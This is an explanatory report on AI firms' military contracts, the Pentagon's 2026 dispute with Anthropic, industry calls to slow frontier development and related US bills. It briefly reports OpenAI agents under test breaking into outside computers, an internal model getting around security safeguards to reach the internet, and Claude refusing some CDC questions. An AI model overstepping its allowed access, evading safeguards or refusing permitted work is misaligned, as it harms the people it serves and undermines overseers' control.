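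On 7 November 2024 Anthropic announced an arrangement with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. It would let American intelligence and defence agencies run Claude, Anthropic's model, inside a Palantir system cleared for secret information. Anthropic's usage policy already made exceptions for selected government agencies, and the company loosened the terms further over time. Judge Rita Lin set out those terms in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

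In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on systems that detect and stop drones attacking American forces. The companies cited the race with China in their announcement. OpenAI said its policy allowed the work because it was defensive. The Washington Post reported that some OpenAI employees were not convinced and asked how the company would know that nobody used the same technology against crewed aircraft.

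In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of things it would not build, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a Google executive, and Demis Hassabis said that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They promised human oversight and respect for international law instead.

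The aim of keeping democracies ahead in AI explains why Google might want to help the American government. It doesn't explain why Google had to drop its promise to stay out of weapons, which had stood for more than six years. Democracies could lead in AI while one company kept that promise.

### What the Pentagon paid

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes, and committed about $2 million of it on the day of the award. In July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million.

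Even the full amounts would be small for these companies. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it could bring in an average of at most about $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which was $4.8 billion according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a compilation of public reports by the investor site Augment. OpenAI's agreement ran for one year, and $200 million is about 1.5% of the roughly $13 billion it took in during 2025. The same sum is less than 0.05% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, which is more than $400 billion.

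A small first contract can lead to larger ones, and the Pentagon has a very large budget. But the companies also seemed to want more than revenue. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered their models to federal agencies for a dollar. Anthropic had spent 18 months in vetting for a top secret facility clearance, which also helps in selling to banks and other cautious customers.

Supplying the military also gives a company allies among the officials who depend on its model. They have reason to want the company to have enough chips and electricity, and to dislike any rule that would delay the next version. They have just as much reason to dislike limits the company sets, because those limits apply to them.

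### Can a careful supplier set terms?

People who defend this work argue that democracies need the best tools, because China's army will use AI whether or not America's does. They also argue that if careful companies refuse to sell, the Pentagon will buy from less careful ones, while a careful company that sells can write limits into its contract.

Employees who object tend to doubt that the limits will last. In May 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts, Time later reported. They thought the work conflicted with Google's own principles, which Google later changed. Human Rights Watch said the change showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Also in 2024, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that commercial models trained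 on data from the open internet are too insecure and unreliable for choosing targets, and that a contract doesn't fix that.

Anthropic is the best test of the second argument because it did set terms. The Pentagon accepted them for about two years and praised the product throughout. But the terms relied on the Pentagon keeping its promise. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Anthropic would probably have learned of any violation from news reports.

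### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

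Both sides seemed to want nearly the same thing. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. The two sides disagreed about who should decide. The Pentagon held that the law already set the limits and an elected government applied them. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

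Amodei replied that the law had not kept up with AI. An agency can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers, for example, and until recently the main protection was that it lacked the staff to read them all. He objected to autonomous weapons because Anthropic didn't think Claude was reliable enough to make decisions for them, given the harm a mistake could cause.

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, had a more practical complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. No commander would want to call a supplier during a battle. Anthropic denied wanting any part in operations. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said its exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility,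 but any company that grants exceptions gets a say in particular cases.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. OpenAI had wanted the government to use the same law to get gas turbines for data centres. Together, the threats implied both that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and that it was essential to them.

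Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". In early March he made the designation formal under two procurement laws. Congress passed the older one in 2010 because it was worried that an adversary might sabotage military computer systems through their suppliers. No American company had previously been treated as that sort of threat after refusing a contract clause.

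OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, which sounds much like what Anthropic had asked for. But OpenAI had accepted use for "all lawful purposes", and its limits relied heavily on existing law and policy, which Amodei thought inadequate. He called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, and apologised for its tone after it leaked.

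The quick replacement supports one part of the foreign-competitor argument: Anthropic accepted a limit and a rival took the business, although this rival was in the same city rather than abroad. In February Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. By June, according to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider. Anthropic kept its limits, but they now applied to much less military work.

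Hegseth's January order also removed the usual reason for a supplier to hold out for limits. DuPont had wanted the same limit on every producer so that nobody could undercut it. The Pentagon, as the buyer, instead barred all suppliers from setting their own limits. A company that wanted to keep some had to find wording the Pentagon would accept, as OpenAI did, or stop supplying it.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic against punishment by the government. Four technology trade associations, whose members include some of Anthropic's competitors, also supported it. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) treats the dispute as a return to the tensions over Project Maven. In 2018, however, Google's employees pushed its management to give up a contract, whereas in 2026 the government pushed Anthropic out because its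 management would not drop its limits.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two procurement laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond before imposing the measures.

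Lin relied on how the Pentagon's explanation had changed. Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then said its real concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, and conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other company's model. The remaining reason was that officials did not trust Anthropic, largely because of what it had told the press. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin thought nobody would write this to a suspected saboteur. She said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but could not use national security as an excuse to punish a critic.

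The appeals court in Washington, which handled the case under the other law, was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the Pentagon during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen Henderson sharply criticised the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one, with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised a "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations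 to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

That fear had some basis. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. But the Pentagon used a different version with fewer restrictions and tested each model before installing it. A contract clause on surveillance doesn't make a model shut down, so the risk that worried Katsas comes mainly from how a company trains its models, and it would have been the same if Anthropic had signed the clause.

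Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, made a better argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a poor one for forbidding an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's February order did.

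The judges differed mainly in how much they deferred to a claim of national security. In the language of securitization, the courts were the audience for Hegseth's move, which Lin rejected and the majority in Washington largely accepted.

As of December 2026 both rulings stand. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the judges will probably rehear it, because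 the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Money and political standing

The dispute cost Anthropic much more than the contract was worth. The company told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the maximum annual payment under the July 2025 agreement. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about being associated with it, and one partner had already switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

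These figures are Anthropic's own, although the government did not rebut them. They seem to conflict with Amodei's statement on 5 March that the designation left the "vast majority" of customers unaffected, mostly because he was describing the formal letter, which covered only work for the Pentagon. The larger estimate included Hegseth's order that contractors stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since February and that its federal contracts were still in place. Lin replied that her injunction had prevented the damage.

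In the prospectus for its share sale, published in October 2026, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned of possible "political backlash" over its positions on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list even unlikely dangers in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning doesn't show that anyone expects the harm.

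Political standing therefore matters more to these companies than the contracts do, partly for financial reasons. An AI company can do without $100 million a year from the Pentagon, but it would find it much harder to lose the business of all the other companies that sell to the Pentagon. Any supplier considering its own limits on military use now has to take that risk into account, even if it never had much military revenue to lose.

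The American military also used chemicals that destroy ozone, but its interest in them was different. It wanted clean circuit boards, and its specifications had long required contractors to clean them with CFC solvents. Many contractors also made civilian electronics, so the requirement kept them using CFCs for those products too. From the late 1980s the Pentagon tested alternatives with the EPA and the electronics industry, and then let contractors use those that worked as well. Halons, related gases that put out fires in tanks and aircraft, were harder to replace. Industrial countries stopped making them at the start of 1994, and the Pentagon kept a reserve for equipment that still needed them.

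## The companies divide, and several ask to be slowed, 2026

In the same week of February 2026 that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract clause, it withdrew its best-known promise about its own products. Its 2023 safety policy required it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors kept going. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace for everyone.

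Kaplan's reason is the foreign-competitor argument with American rivals in place of foreign ones. The other reason is a claim about everyone's safety, and it holds only if Anthropic makes other companies more careful by staying in the race. As far as outsiders know, the old promise had never stopped a training run. But its trigger was fixed, so it didn't depend on what managers thought at the time. The new condition is easy to escape, because when several companies are a few months apart, each can honestly believe that another is ahead.

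In May Anthropic published a paper on who would lead in AI in 2028, and again asked for tighter controls on chips. The company wrote that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI might remove that need. This fear is more specific than the fear of losing market share, and it supports chip controls fairly well. It is a weaker reason for American companies to hurry, because an authoritarian government doesn't need the world's best model to read everyone's messages.

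In June Amodei asked that the government be able to test dangerous models and block them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, a newsletter, writes that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days that month and then restricted OpenAI's. If that's right, the government could already stop a model but lacked a law setting out when it may.

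### Two letters in July

In July OpenAI's agents, while under test, broke into outside computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By mid-September nearly 1,400 had signed, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an interview with two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The signers asked for the means to slow down, a smaller request than a slowdown itself. The main thing missing was verification. Companies train models inside private data centres, so a company that slows can't easily prove it to a rival or check whether the rival has slowed too. Singer said the science of verification was still young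 and nobody yet knew what was technically possible.

Another industry letter that month opposed broad limits on Chinese open-weight models. Several kinds of company gain from such models, whoever trained them. A start-up that builds its product on a free model pays only for the computers to run it. Cloud providers rent out those computers, and Nvidia sells the chips inside them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which charge for access to closed models, lose customers to the free ones, so a limit on Chinese models would help them commercially even if they wanted it for other reasons.

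A ban would also be as hard to enforce as Meta's ban on military use of Llama, and it would mostly restrict American companies that obey the law.

### What convinced Amodei

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced the post nine days later, by which time it had reached about 172 million people. The same week Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gave the opposite warning, that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

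On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced the industry must slow down, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. He attributed the speedup mainly to companies using AI to build the next generation of AI. He thought this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

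The July incident was the other. It did little damage, but Amodei thought a more capable group of agents with the same faults might, in six to twelve months, take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He called this a worry and offered no calculation. The evidence for the faster progress is better. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

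Amodei also thought that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn how to control powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026, he argued, models had the faults that researchers needed to study, so more time had become useful. He thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to improve alignment (getting models to act as people intend). His view of 2023 is hard to reconcile with his Senate testimony that year, in which he said that a substantial slowdown might be necessary to let the government test models.

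He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this needs government help, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.
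3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and asked governments to require the same of its competitors, but the limits on speed would have to wait for its rivals and the U.S. government.

### The part China plays

Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as "the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian governments, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, he feared, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the risks that American developers were trying to prevent. If the Chinese developers got away with it, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones controlled by AI (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). Amodei also asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chip-making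 equipment to China, and to stop smuggling and the use of data centres abroad to get around the controls, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

He was returning to his 2023 idea that chip controls would give the country "breathing room", but he now treated the room as something like a budget:

longest slowdown without China's agreement = American lead over China

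Chip controls extend the American lead over China, so they also give the country more time to slow down without losing that lead. In 2025 OpenAI had cited competition with China as a reason to have no binding rules. Amodei instead treated it as a limit on how long rules could hold companies back. Within that limit he wanted the same rule for every American developer, and a longer slowdown would depend on Beijing.

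China's foreign ministry called the talk of slowing down "fearmongering". The plan asked China to cooperate on safety while cutting off its supply of chips, which would support any suspicion in Beijing that the safety talk was a way to hold China back. Singer thought China's position might change once its companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. Later in September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

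Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI would obey Chinese generals. This criticism is only partly fair, because the first danger Amodei listed was that Chinese developers would lose control of their models. Bauschard's better point is that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or the American AI industry if they came to believe that an overwhelming American advantage was about to become permanent. In that case chip controls would buy time for safety work while making a conflict more likely.

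### Agreement in nine hours

Amodei published at 10 a.m. Within an hour Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair, wrote that the direction was correct and the details needed work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives these times. Microsoft's chief executive also agreed, according to Parekh. Two days earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed slowing down.

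None of the replies named a limit or a date. The companies had not agreed on what they would be slowing. Leicht listed several possibilities, including the models' abilities, the computing power used to develop them, and how a company divides its resources between selling existing models and building new ones. A company could slow down by one of these measures and speed up by another. Altman did add one concrete decision, that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

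David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic in June of seeking regulatory capture, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. According to Berkowitz, he wrote that otherwise people would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". This was a sensible test, because a company that wants a rule only to burden its rivals has no reason to follow it alone. It was also severe, because a company that sincerely fears being overtaken might refuse to go first too.

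President Trump rejected the idea in a series of posts about winning the race. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised his instincts. On 29 September Trump told an audience in Washington, "We can’t stifle it, and we’re leading by a lot." He said the race with China would have a winner and a loser, and he had not wanted to do much with China on AI "because we're leading".

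Trump and Amodei agreed that the United States was ahead, but Amodei thought the lead gave the country room to slow down, while Trump thought it made slowing down unnecessary. Together with Bessent's warning, the administration's position meant that no lead could justify a slowdown, because a narrow one would be too dangerous to reduce and a wide one meant that nothing needed fixing.

### The accord of 29 September

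That afternoon the heads of the largest AI companies signed a one-page agreement at the White House, the Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signers as Trump, Amodei, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

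The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to have an independent outside auditor check whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would read the internal and external auditors' reports. The signers also agreed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law.

None of this limits how fast a company may develop AI or how capable its models may become. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", so in practice a company that breaks it faces embarrassment. He said a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. Speaker Mike Johnson described the accord as a statement of principles and standards (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Some companies were already doing parts of what they promised.

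The accord has some value, because a board committee that receives a bad audit can't later say it didn't know, which could matter in a lawsuit. But Amodei had asked for limits on speed, and Washington responded with audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

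OpenAI did more that month than the accord required. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal one got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The day before the signing, it also halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". These were real sacrifices, but OpenAI was responding to specific faults in its own systems, as most manufacturers would.

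### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf argued against letting the industry design its own limits. He thought that Amodei believed what he wrote but put his business ahead of his concern. "He is not worried enough to delay going public", Karpf wrote, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. He also thought that every one of the proposals would help Anthropic, partly because it already did much of the testing that it wanted the government to require of everyone.

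Karpf mainly criticized the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared with the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. An evaluator whom Anthropic invites in, he argued, is more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. If evaluators earn much less than the engineers they work with, they will apply for the engineers' jobs. If the pay is equal, it will probably come from the same investors who own shares in Anthropic.

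This is a strong argument against voluntary evaluators, though Amodei had asked governments to make other companies accept them. It is a weaker argument against evaluators in general, because an outsider who can read internal records may still find things that a company would have kept quiet, and can publish or resign. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's research was inconvenient for the company, since it came in the same month as the share sale.

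Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters that day and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke to the protesters. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the promise it had dropped in February.

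Amodei defends Anthropic's approach as a "race to the top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up everyone else. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that the strategy starts two races at once, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that this is a mistake if even the best practices anyone reaches are inadequate. The disagreement is therefore about whether good practice at one company can make the technology safe. The signers doubt it, and Anthropic's record can't settle the question because nobody has yet built the systems they fear.

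### Anthropic's second proposal

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked Congress for a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

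Amodei also wanted a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. A company that finished its eighth model in January, for example, would have to keep using its seventh to help build its ninth until March or April. He wanted a regulator to be able to extend the period substantially.

He still opposed a full pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also still wanted export controls and backed three bills on the subject: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which supporters hoped to attach to the annual defence bill.

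Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to at least January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was unsatisfactory. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, it had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improved the filters that catch misuse. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic would also try out the waiting period itself, for 14 days.

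Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, as the shares rose about 7% that morning. But the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, and the rise could have had other causes.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, described the gap between the 14 days Anthropic was willing to wait alone and the 60 to 90 days it wanted the law to require of everyone as a sign of pressure from investors. That may be right, but the competitor argument also predicts the gap, because a company loses ground if it waits while its rivals don't. Companies rarely put a number on how much competition holds them back, as Anthropic did here.

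### How much time would a wait buy?

The available models suggest that a waiting period would gain less time than Amodei hoped. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a computer model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how long a wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait, using an AI model that is only slightly worse. Amodei had written of gaining "an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of a year.

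The AI Futures Project's own estimates are similar. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives them for two milestones:

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

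Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay alone would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Because the rest of the company's research continues, the delay can be expensive for Anthropic, which may bring a product to market six weeks late, and still do very little to slow the arrival of the systems it worries about.

Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland describes them as highly uncertain. A rough check gives a figure of the same order. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), which calls the promise inadequate, supposes six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped for 14 days for each generation, the pauses would total 84 days.

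Lifland still welcomed the idea. He wanted a longer wait, and limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research, which would slow the work between releases too. He also disagreed with Amodei about China. He thinks safety will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, so a deal with Beijing is probably essential. He wanted American companies to pause their research first, to show China they were serious, and to resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei thinks a pause would use up the advantage that keeps the country safe. Which of them is right depends largely on how Beijing would respond to an American pause, which nobody has tried.

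### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the charge of capture

Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published a memo arguing that people must keep control over their future. They wanted the industry to adopt shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and each company to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. They warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding.

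OpenAI's memo proposed a cap on AI capability that would rise as safeguards improved, whereas Anthropic had proposed limiting the pace of development. A cap fits the danger better if the danger depends on how capable a system is, but it is harder to enforce than a waiting period because someone has to measure capability rather than just count days. Although it was only a memo, it differed greatly from OpenAI's 2025 request for a voluntary partnership.

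The same day, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a global pact to ensure that humans always control AI, and Hassabis endorsed the call. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him as looking forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Of the three companies, Google DeepMind had offered the least. The day before, it had credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models.

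Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. He wrote that testing and evaluators are fixed costs, which a big laboratory selling one family of models can absorb but which would crush the "long tail of small custom models" that ordinary businesses are building. VandeHei and Allen reply that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. That is true, but in saying so they more or less concede that the rules might reach small companies.

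Amodei's text contains a better reply. The duties he listed apply to frontier AI companies and frontier models, so a firm adapting a small model for its accounts department would have none of them. A company training a frontier model spends so much on computing that a team of testers adds little to its costs. If Congress set the threshold for these duties too low, Sacks would be right, and frontier companies would have a reason to keep it there.

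Amodei also gave up two things that a company trying to capture its regulator would normally want. He opposed broad preemption, writing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes by carelessness. In 2025 OpenAI had wanted federal protection from both state rules and liability.

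Anthropic partly passed the test Sacks had set in September, since it had delayed a training run without waiting for the government. Karpf's version of the charge holds up better than Sacks's. A law like this would make competitors pay for things that Anthropic already does, and Anthropic would have had a large part in writing it. Safety rules often favour the firm that prepared for them first, as DuPont's rivals suspected in 1987, which is a reason for somebody else to draft the details.

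### What the law requires

Nothing the companies said or did in the autumn created a legal duty to slow down. Anthropic can shorten its 14-day wait at any time, and OpenAI can resume a training run without anyone's permission.

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

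Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is close to the licence Altman suggested in 2023 and rejected in 2025. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, is closest to what Amodei wants. It would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take effect 18 months after it passed, but in September Amodei described a danger six to twelve months away.

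This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Lotz writes that the next Congress will have a different balance of power and that calls for restrictions are growing. Trump would still have to sign any bill it passes, or two-thirds of both houses would have to vote to override his veto.

The binding rules so far come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give companies 72 hours to report an incident. An Illinois law will add yearly independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws limits how fast a company can train its next model.

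## Testing the China argument: the size of the lead and the effect on policy

The state laws put little of the American lead over China at risk. A compulsory wait between models could cost more of it.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, makes one of the most forceful cases for staying ahead. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, which a dictatorship could use to conquer other countries and control its people completely. He also thought a lead made AI safer, because evenly matched sides would each drop precautions for fear of the other. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic similarly hoped that democracies could secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck race.

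This argument is better than the usual claim that rules help China, because it gives people who are afraid of AI a reason to want America ahead. It also implies that the country should at some point give up part of its lead to be more cautious, since a lead that nobody is allowed to use doesn't improve safety. Whether a particular rule is too burdensome depends on how long the lead is, whether China is trying to close it, and how much the rule would shorten it.

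### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most careful public estimate of the lead comes from CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated until then, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

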